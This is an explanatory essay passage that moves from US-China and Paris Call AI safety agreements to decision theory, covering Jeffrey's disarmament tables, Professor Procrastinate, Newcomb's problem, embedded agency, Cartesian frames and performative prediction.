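The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke also reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

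Each leader could have ordered his own armed forces to keep humans involved without waiting for the other. But neither could be sure on his own that the other side was doing the same, and an unwritten agreement adds little assurance. Guardrails on commercial AI would be harder still, because the companies that build it would have to comply.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signers. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

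In Paris, sixteen participants made promises that they could mostly keep by themselves and left out the ones that needed everybody, so "the world must agree on AI safety" would be the wrong description of what happened. A company that signed can have its own models tested whatever Google does, so others' absence doesn't excuse it from keeping that promise. Signers can also share alerts with each other, though they will miss incidents elsewhere. A common limit on risk is different, because a developer outside the group could exceed it. The governments that signed can regulate what Google and Meta sell in their own countries, but they can't decide what those companies train in the US.

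### Proposals meant to create the missing actor

Supporters of a halt or a deal can reply that they know this "we" doesn't exist yet and are trying to create it. Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A this way, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready. On this view, the US and China's refusal to accept the deal today is no objection, because the plan is meant for a later time when they might accept it.

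The defence is sound if the writers treat agreement as uncertain and name something that an existing actor can do to make it more likely. It is stronger if that step would be worth taking even without an agreement. For example, the chip registry would help the US understand where computing power is, whether or not China signed a deal. Scher and colleagues' hotlines would be useful in a crisis even if no halt followed.

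Other preparatory steps are harder to judge. Marsh considers measures that would strengthen America's position in a race, such as improving its ability to sabotage foreign data centres. These could give China more reason to seek a deal and the US less, so they might make an agreement either more or less likely, even if they are described as preparation for cooperation.

It also matters whether a policy would do any good if only part of the "we" adopted it. Campaigners against landmines persuaded 122 countries to sign a ban in 1997, although the US, Russia and China stayed out. The ban was still useful without them because each country that stopped laying mines prevented some injuries. A ban on superintelligence signed by every country except the US and China would achieve much less, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

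The defence fails when a writer uses an imagined "we" to reject the choices that real actors have. Someone may campaign for a global halt and still advise a company on how to test the model it will release next month. But an adviser who says that testing is pointless because "we" should not be building the model at all gives the company no help with the decision it faces. Advocates of racing can make the same mistake by opposing a modest agreement because "we" should simply win.

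People who advocate a race can also create the actor they call for. A commission that urges Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for superintelligence may bring that project about, and China's planners will read the recommendation too. If they respond by speeding up, the commission can cite this as proof that the race was inevitable.

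## Are there cases in which the line between option and environment is disputed?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own later choices are options now, which matters for almost any long plan. They also disagree about whether a person controls a reliable prediction of their choice, or the behaviour of an exact copy of themselves. These questions rarely matter in ordinary planning, because few of the things people plan around depend on how the planner reasons. A more common difficulty is that the environment reacts to the planner. Nobody disputes the line there, but a planner can easily misclassify a factor as an option or as part of the environment.

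### Savage, Jeffrey and the disarmament tables

Savage, who devised the example of the sixth egg, kept acts and states strictly apart. In his theory, each state has the same probability whatever the agent does. So if one act is better than another in every state, the agent should prefer it, a rule called dominance. The rule fails when the state depends on the act, as with the man driving home from a party, so Savage required people to describe their problems in a way that avoids this dependence.

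The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped that requirement in 1965. *Decision Theory* explains why with his example of a nation deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. The values might be:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is 50 points better in both columns, so dominance favours it. But someone who believes in deterrence thinks that war is much less likely if both sides are armed:

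| | Probability of war | Probability of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Disarm | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Jeffrey weights each value by the probability of the state given the act. Arming then scores 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming scores 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30, so the nation should arm.

The example does not show that deterrence works. With these values, arming is better only if disarming raises the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who expects the probability to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 should disarm, because disarming then scores 10.

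Savage could reach Jeffrey's answer by redrawing the columns, as with the customers who keep whatever default they find. If disarming never prevents a war, the probabilities imply a 10 percent chance of war either way, a 70 percent chance of war only if the nation disarms, and a 20 percent chance of peace either way. Jeffrey worried that people may be unable to find such columns, which describe how a rival would respond to something that may never happen.

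Jeffrey's theory has a drawback too, since it needs something other than its formula to pick out the agent's options. Jeffrey later explained in *Decision* that the theory puts the agent's choices and the rest of nature into a single space of possibilities. The formula can therefore score any statement, including "tomorrow will be sunny". Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" would score very highly, although nobody can now bring it about. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options, and philosophers have written little about where that set comes from.

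### Is next month's review an option today?

A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes it, the student will get no offer. She can write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never write it. Holly Smith published the original version of this case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed another version in 1986.

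*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) sets out the two main answers. Actualists treat next month's review as something to predict, and think she should decline because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists treat the review as something she can choose, and think she should agree because agreeing is part of the best series of acts open to her over her life.

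The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily by treating a bad habit as an excuse. Simple versions also produce incompatible duties. Procrastinate ought to decline, but she also ought to agree and write the review, since that would be better still. Possibilism faces the objection that following it can bring about the worst outcome. It implies that Procrastinate would have a duty to agree even if having no offer would drive the student to suicide.

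Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and perhaps a conditional duty to decline given that she won't write it. Some also accept that a friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. So the two camps can give the same advice while disagreeing about what she is obliged to do. Someone who only wants a plan that works can use that advice.

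A third position makes the answer depend on what she can settle today. Smith came to favour a test of this kind, on which a person is now able to do something later if wanting now to do it later would lead them to do it. The review is already an option if a firm decision today would get it written, but it is something to forecast if she would put it off whatever she decided today.

Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose that agreeing and writing the review is worth 100, declining is worth 50, and agreeing but not writing it is worth 0. If Procrastinate has a 30 percent chance of writing the review once she agrees, agreeing is worth 30, so she should decline. But suppose she could also promise a colleague a draft by Friday, which would be a 5-point inconvenience and raise the chance to 80 percent. Agreeing would then be worth 75. A possibilist who plans as if the chance were 100 percent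 overstates Procrastinate's present control, while an actualist who overlooks the promise understates it.

These figures replace the usual assumption that there is a definite fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the dispute for people who think free choice requires an open future.

Whether the review counts as an option or as part of the environment also changes over time. Brian Skyrms notes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that an option can go from being a consequence to being an act to being part of the state of the world. The review is now a possible consequence of agreeing, next month it will be an act, and after that it will be part of the state of the world. A plan that runs for years has to be revised as this happens.

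### Are options only decisions?

Hedden argues that a person's options are only the decisions they can make at that moment. In his main example, Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She is able to wade across, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If "wade across" is an option, its expected value leaves out what happens if she tries and fails, because it covers only outcomes in which she gets across.

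Suppose crossing is worth 100, being swept away −200, and turning back 40, and Jane gives herself a 70 percent chance of crossing. Listing "wade across" as an option treats the current and her own strength as under her control, so the option is worth 100 and she should cross. If the option is "decide to wade across", it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10, so she should turn back.

Hedden also wants two people with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options. Suppose Jane has a double who feels exactly as she does but isn't strong enough to cross. Neither can tell which of them she is, so advice for one to cross and the other to turn back would be no use to either.

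On this view, Procrastinate can decide today to agree or to decline. Whether she can also decide today to write the review depends on what it takes to make a decision. One theory Hedden considers is that people can't decide to do something if they believe the decision would have no effect. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated this with an offer of a large sum for deciding now to drink a mild toxin later. The person gets the money even if they never drink the toxin, but someone who expects to change their mind can't sincerely decide to drink it.

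*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) makes the main objection to Hedden, which is that even a decision depends on the outside world. In one of Koon's examples, a guardian angel watches over someone who can invest savings wisely, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. The angel would alter the person's brain before they could decide to jump. Jumping is therefore not an option, although nothing in the person's beliefs or desires rules it out.

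Koon also derives an absurd conclusion from two of Hedden's requirements. Any person could have a double in exactly the same state of mind who is about to be killed by a bus. The double has no time to decide, so it has no options. If people in the same state of mind must have the same options, then nobody has any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the mind, and proposes treating them as detailed combinations of the smallest movements, physical or mental, that a person can consciously control. On this view, people have an enormous number of options and can still be wrong about which ones they have.

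This dispute makes little difference for planning, since Hedden and Koon would both replace "wade across" with something closer to "step into the water". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point, arguing that "turn on the light" should not count as an option when a button may or may not be a light switch. He adds that Hedden is wrong to attribute the faulty definition to Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis. This is supported by a passage Hedden quotes, in which Jeffrey limits options to what an agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true".

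### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. One box contains $1,000. A second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. A being that is very good at predicting such choices has already put the million in the second box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

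Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. Among people who take only the second box, 99 percent find the million. Among those who take both, 1 percent do. The averages are:

- Second box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The million is already either in the box or not, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way. If *q* is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000.

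Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice in P(e | a) as an observation, while causal decision theory treats it as an intervention, which Pearl writes as P(e | do(a)). The two interpretations usually agree, as they do in the disarmament case, where arming is assumed to cause peace.

A third family of theories changes the definition of the agent instead. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described in 2017, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. If the predictor works by running or modelling that procedure, the output determines the agent's choice and, almost always, the prediction.

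| Theory | How it treats the prediction | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Its probability changes with the news of one's choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | Fixed before the choice | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
| Functional | An output of the procedure that makes the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The case against evidential decision theory is clearest when an action and an outcome share a cause. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. The hypothesis was wrong, but *Decision* works through what a smoker who believed it should do. Suppose 30 percent of smokers carry the gene. Carriers have a 90 percent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 percent chance of cancer. For non-carriers, the chances are 50 percent and 1 percent. About 9.3 percent of those who continue will then get cancer,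 compared with 2.5 percent of those who quit.

Jeffrey's original formula counts that difference in favour of quitting. But on this hypothesis quitting protects nobody, because it can't change anyone's genes. Functional decision theory gives the same answer as causal decision theory here, because the gene does not run or model the smoker's reasoning.

Jeffrey eventually questioned whether such cases are decisions at all. If a gene has already fixed the smoker's odds of continuing at 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, then neither continuing nor quitting is an option, and the smoker is only finding out which odds apply. He compared Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which every step makes sense but the whole does not. His objection is more convincing for the smoker than for Newcomb's boxes because, as he remarks, anyone can reach out and take one box or two.

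### Two prisoners who think alike

Prisoners Alma and Boris must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If both confess, each serves 5. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 10. Whatever Boris does, Alma serves less time by confessing, so she should confess according to causal decision theory.

Now suppose Boris is an exact copy of Alma in an identical cell. They will reason identically and make the same choice, so each will serve 1 year if they stay silent or 5 years if they confess. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend silence. Causal decision theory still recommends confessing, because Alma's choice has no causal effect on Boris's.

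If Boris is merely similar to Alma, the answer under evidential decision theory depends on how similar he is. Let *s* be the probability that he does the same as Alma. She serves an average of *s* + 10(1 − *s*) years if she stays silent and 5*s* years if she confesses, so silence is better if *s* is above about 71 percent. Functional decision theory has no such simple formula. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for MIRI, mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over an exact copy of itself and that this control drops sharply when the resemblance is looser, but they leave open how this would work.

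They also discuss updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand. In their example, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. She loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But Bob understands how she reasons. If she would show a low card, he knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 when it is. Showing only low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents. Her best move with a low card depends on whether she is choosing a single act or a rule for both cards.

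Much of the disagreement disappears if the choice comes early enough. Even by causal reasoning, someone who can settle their habits before the predictor examines them does better to become a person who takes one box. Likewise, a programmer who writes one program to run in both cells can choose silence for both. The dispute remains for an agent that starts deliberating after the prediction or the copying.

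The dispute therefore has little bearing on most people's plans. A rival company may think along similar lines, but it has different information and aims, and few people could defend a figure for *s*. A planner who assumes that their own restraint determines whether a rival shows restraint usually overstates their control. The dispute would matter more for a program that knows other copies of itself face the same choice.

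### Agents inside their environment

Copies are one example of a wider problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only through the screen, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than it, is made of the same material, and may share it with copies of herself. Which action she takes is itself a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with ones she won't take.

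A choice between $5 and $10 shows what can go wrong. Suppose a program knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each action would earn. If it finds a proof that "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0," it takes the $5. That makes the statement true, because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. So a program that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the smaller sum.

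Making the agent occasionally act at random often helps, because it learns what the other action earns. But a random act may have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who can read character would never hire a guard disposed to steal.

People have no trouble taking the $10, and the example is about the theory of agents more than a likely fault in products. But it shows that the tables used in decision theory depend on someone outside the problem having already separated the agent from everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work".

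### Several ways to divide one world

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, make the separation between options and environment explicit and allow more than one way to draw it. A frame has a set of options *A*, a set of environments *E*, and a rule that assigns a resulting world *a · e* to each option *a* and environment *e*.

- An agent can ensure an event if at least one of its options brings the event about in every environment.
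- An agent can prevent an event if at least one of its options rules the event out in every environment.
- An event is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it.

Take a simplified version of the monitoring software, with the developer choosing the row:

| | Customer leaves it alone | Customer tries to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | On | On |
| Can be switched off | On | Off |

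The developer can ensure that the monitoring is on by building it in without an off switch, but can't ensure that it is off, because a customer might leave it on even if there is a switch. So "the monitoring is on" is ensurable but not controllable. "The software has an off switch" is controllable, because the developer decides whether to include one. The developer can neither ensure nor prevent "the customer tries to switch the monitoring off".

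The same four worlds divide differently into options and environment if the customer is the agent. The customer controls whether they try to switch the monitoring off, and the off switch is part of the environment. If we instead treat the developer and customer as one agent that can pick any of the four cells, everything in the table is controllable, including whether the monitoring is on.

Alma and her copy can be divided in the same way. If Alma is the agent, she can prevent "both stay silent" by confessing, but she can't ensure it. If the agent is the procedure that both of them follow, the event is controllable. The dispute between causal and functional decision theory is partly about which of these frames a person should use when deciding.

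The definitions also imply that no event can be both controllable and fully observable, where "observable" means the agent can make its choice depend on the event in any way it likes. Otherwise the agent could decide to bring the event about exactly when the event does not happen. This agrees with the rule for influence diagrams that nobody can observe a variable that responds to a decision before that decision is made.

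The mathematics does not determine which frame is right. For ordinary plans, that depends on who will actually decide together. A developer with an enforceable contract with its customer may be able to use the third frame, at least for what the contract covers, but one that only hopes for cooperation should use the first. Many policy proposals that say "we" use the third frame without any such contract.

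### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some environments respond to the planner's own predictions. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this performative prediction. For example, a bank may charge more interest to borrowers it thinks are likely to default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

Suppose the true default rate is 5 percent plus half of whatever rate the bank forecasts. If the bank forecasts 4 percent and sets its interest accordingly, 7 percent of borrowers default. The bank then updates its forecast to 7 percent, and 8.5 percent default. Further updates bring the forecast to 10 percent, where it stays, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

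The forecast is now exactly right, and the bank may conclude that one borrower in ten defaults whatever it does. But if it went back to the interest rate that suited a forecast of 4 percent, only 7 percent would default. That might be more profitable, depending on how much interest the bank gave up. The bank can't weigh this trade-off if it treats the 10 percent default rate as a fact about borrowers.

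Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that differ in this example. A model is performatively stable if, once people have responded to it, no other model would do better on the resulting data. It is performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that would result from people's responses to that model. Repeated retraining can reach stability without reaching optimality. They prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough, but convergence doesn't show that the planner has accounted for its own influence.

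Here the line is clear. The bank chooses the interest rate, and borrowers' defaults are part of the environment that the bank influences. The bank's data hide that influence, which is a much more common problem than Newcomb's.

### Beliefs that only the chosen path can test

A planner's forecasts can also be accurate for every option it chooses and wrong for all the others. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a huge catalogue of possible business models and a set of theories about what they would earn. It picks a business model, sees the result and updates its beliefs, but it never sees what the others would have earned.

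The paper proves that such a market approaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and makes the best choices given its beliefs. Better business models in the catalogue may still go untried. This can happen even though the model's assumptions favour the agents. For instance, one of their theories is assumed to be correct about the results they will observe.

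A sensible agent might stop looking for better options, as in this example. Business model A earns 60 a year, as the agent expects. The agent thinks business model B has a 20 percent chance of earning 80 a year and otherwise earns 30, an average of 40. In fact B earns 80. By the agent's estimate, trying B for a year would cost 20 on average and gain an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 in every later year. An agent that plans five years ahead expects to gain only 16 in the later years, so it never tries B. One that plans ten years ahead expects to gain 36, so it does. The first agent will see its forecast for A confirmed every year but will get no evidence about B.

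This case resembles that of the program that takes $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worthless. In both, a false belief about an option stops the agent from taking it and discovering the mistake. But the program's belief comes from a flaw in its logic, whereas the firm's agent has reasonably decided that an experiment isn't worth running. More records of the same choice won't correct the agent's belief, just as more data from careful driving won't help a world model predict crashes.

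In the paper's model, a manager can restart the search by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue. The paper assumes, but does not show, that people can recognise when a catalogue is incomplete and AI agents can't. It also finds that managers may choose not to intervene if the current plan is profitable enough, so a firm can keep an inferior plan that nobody has compared with anything else.
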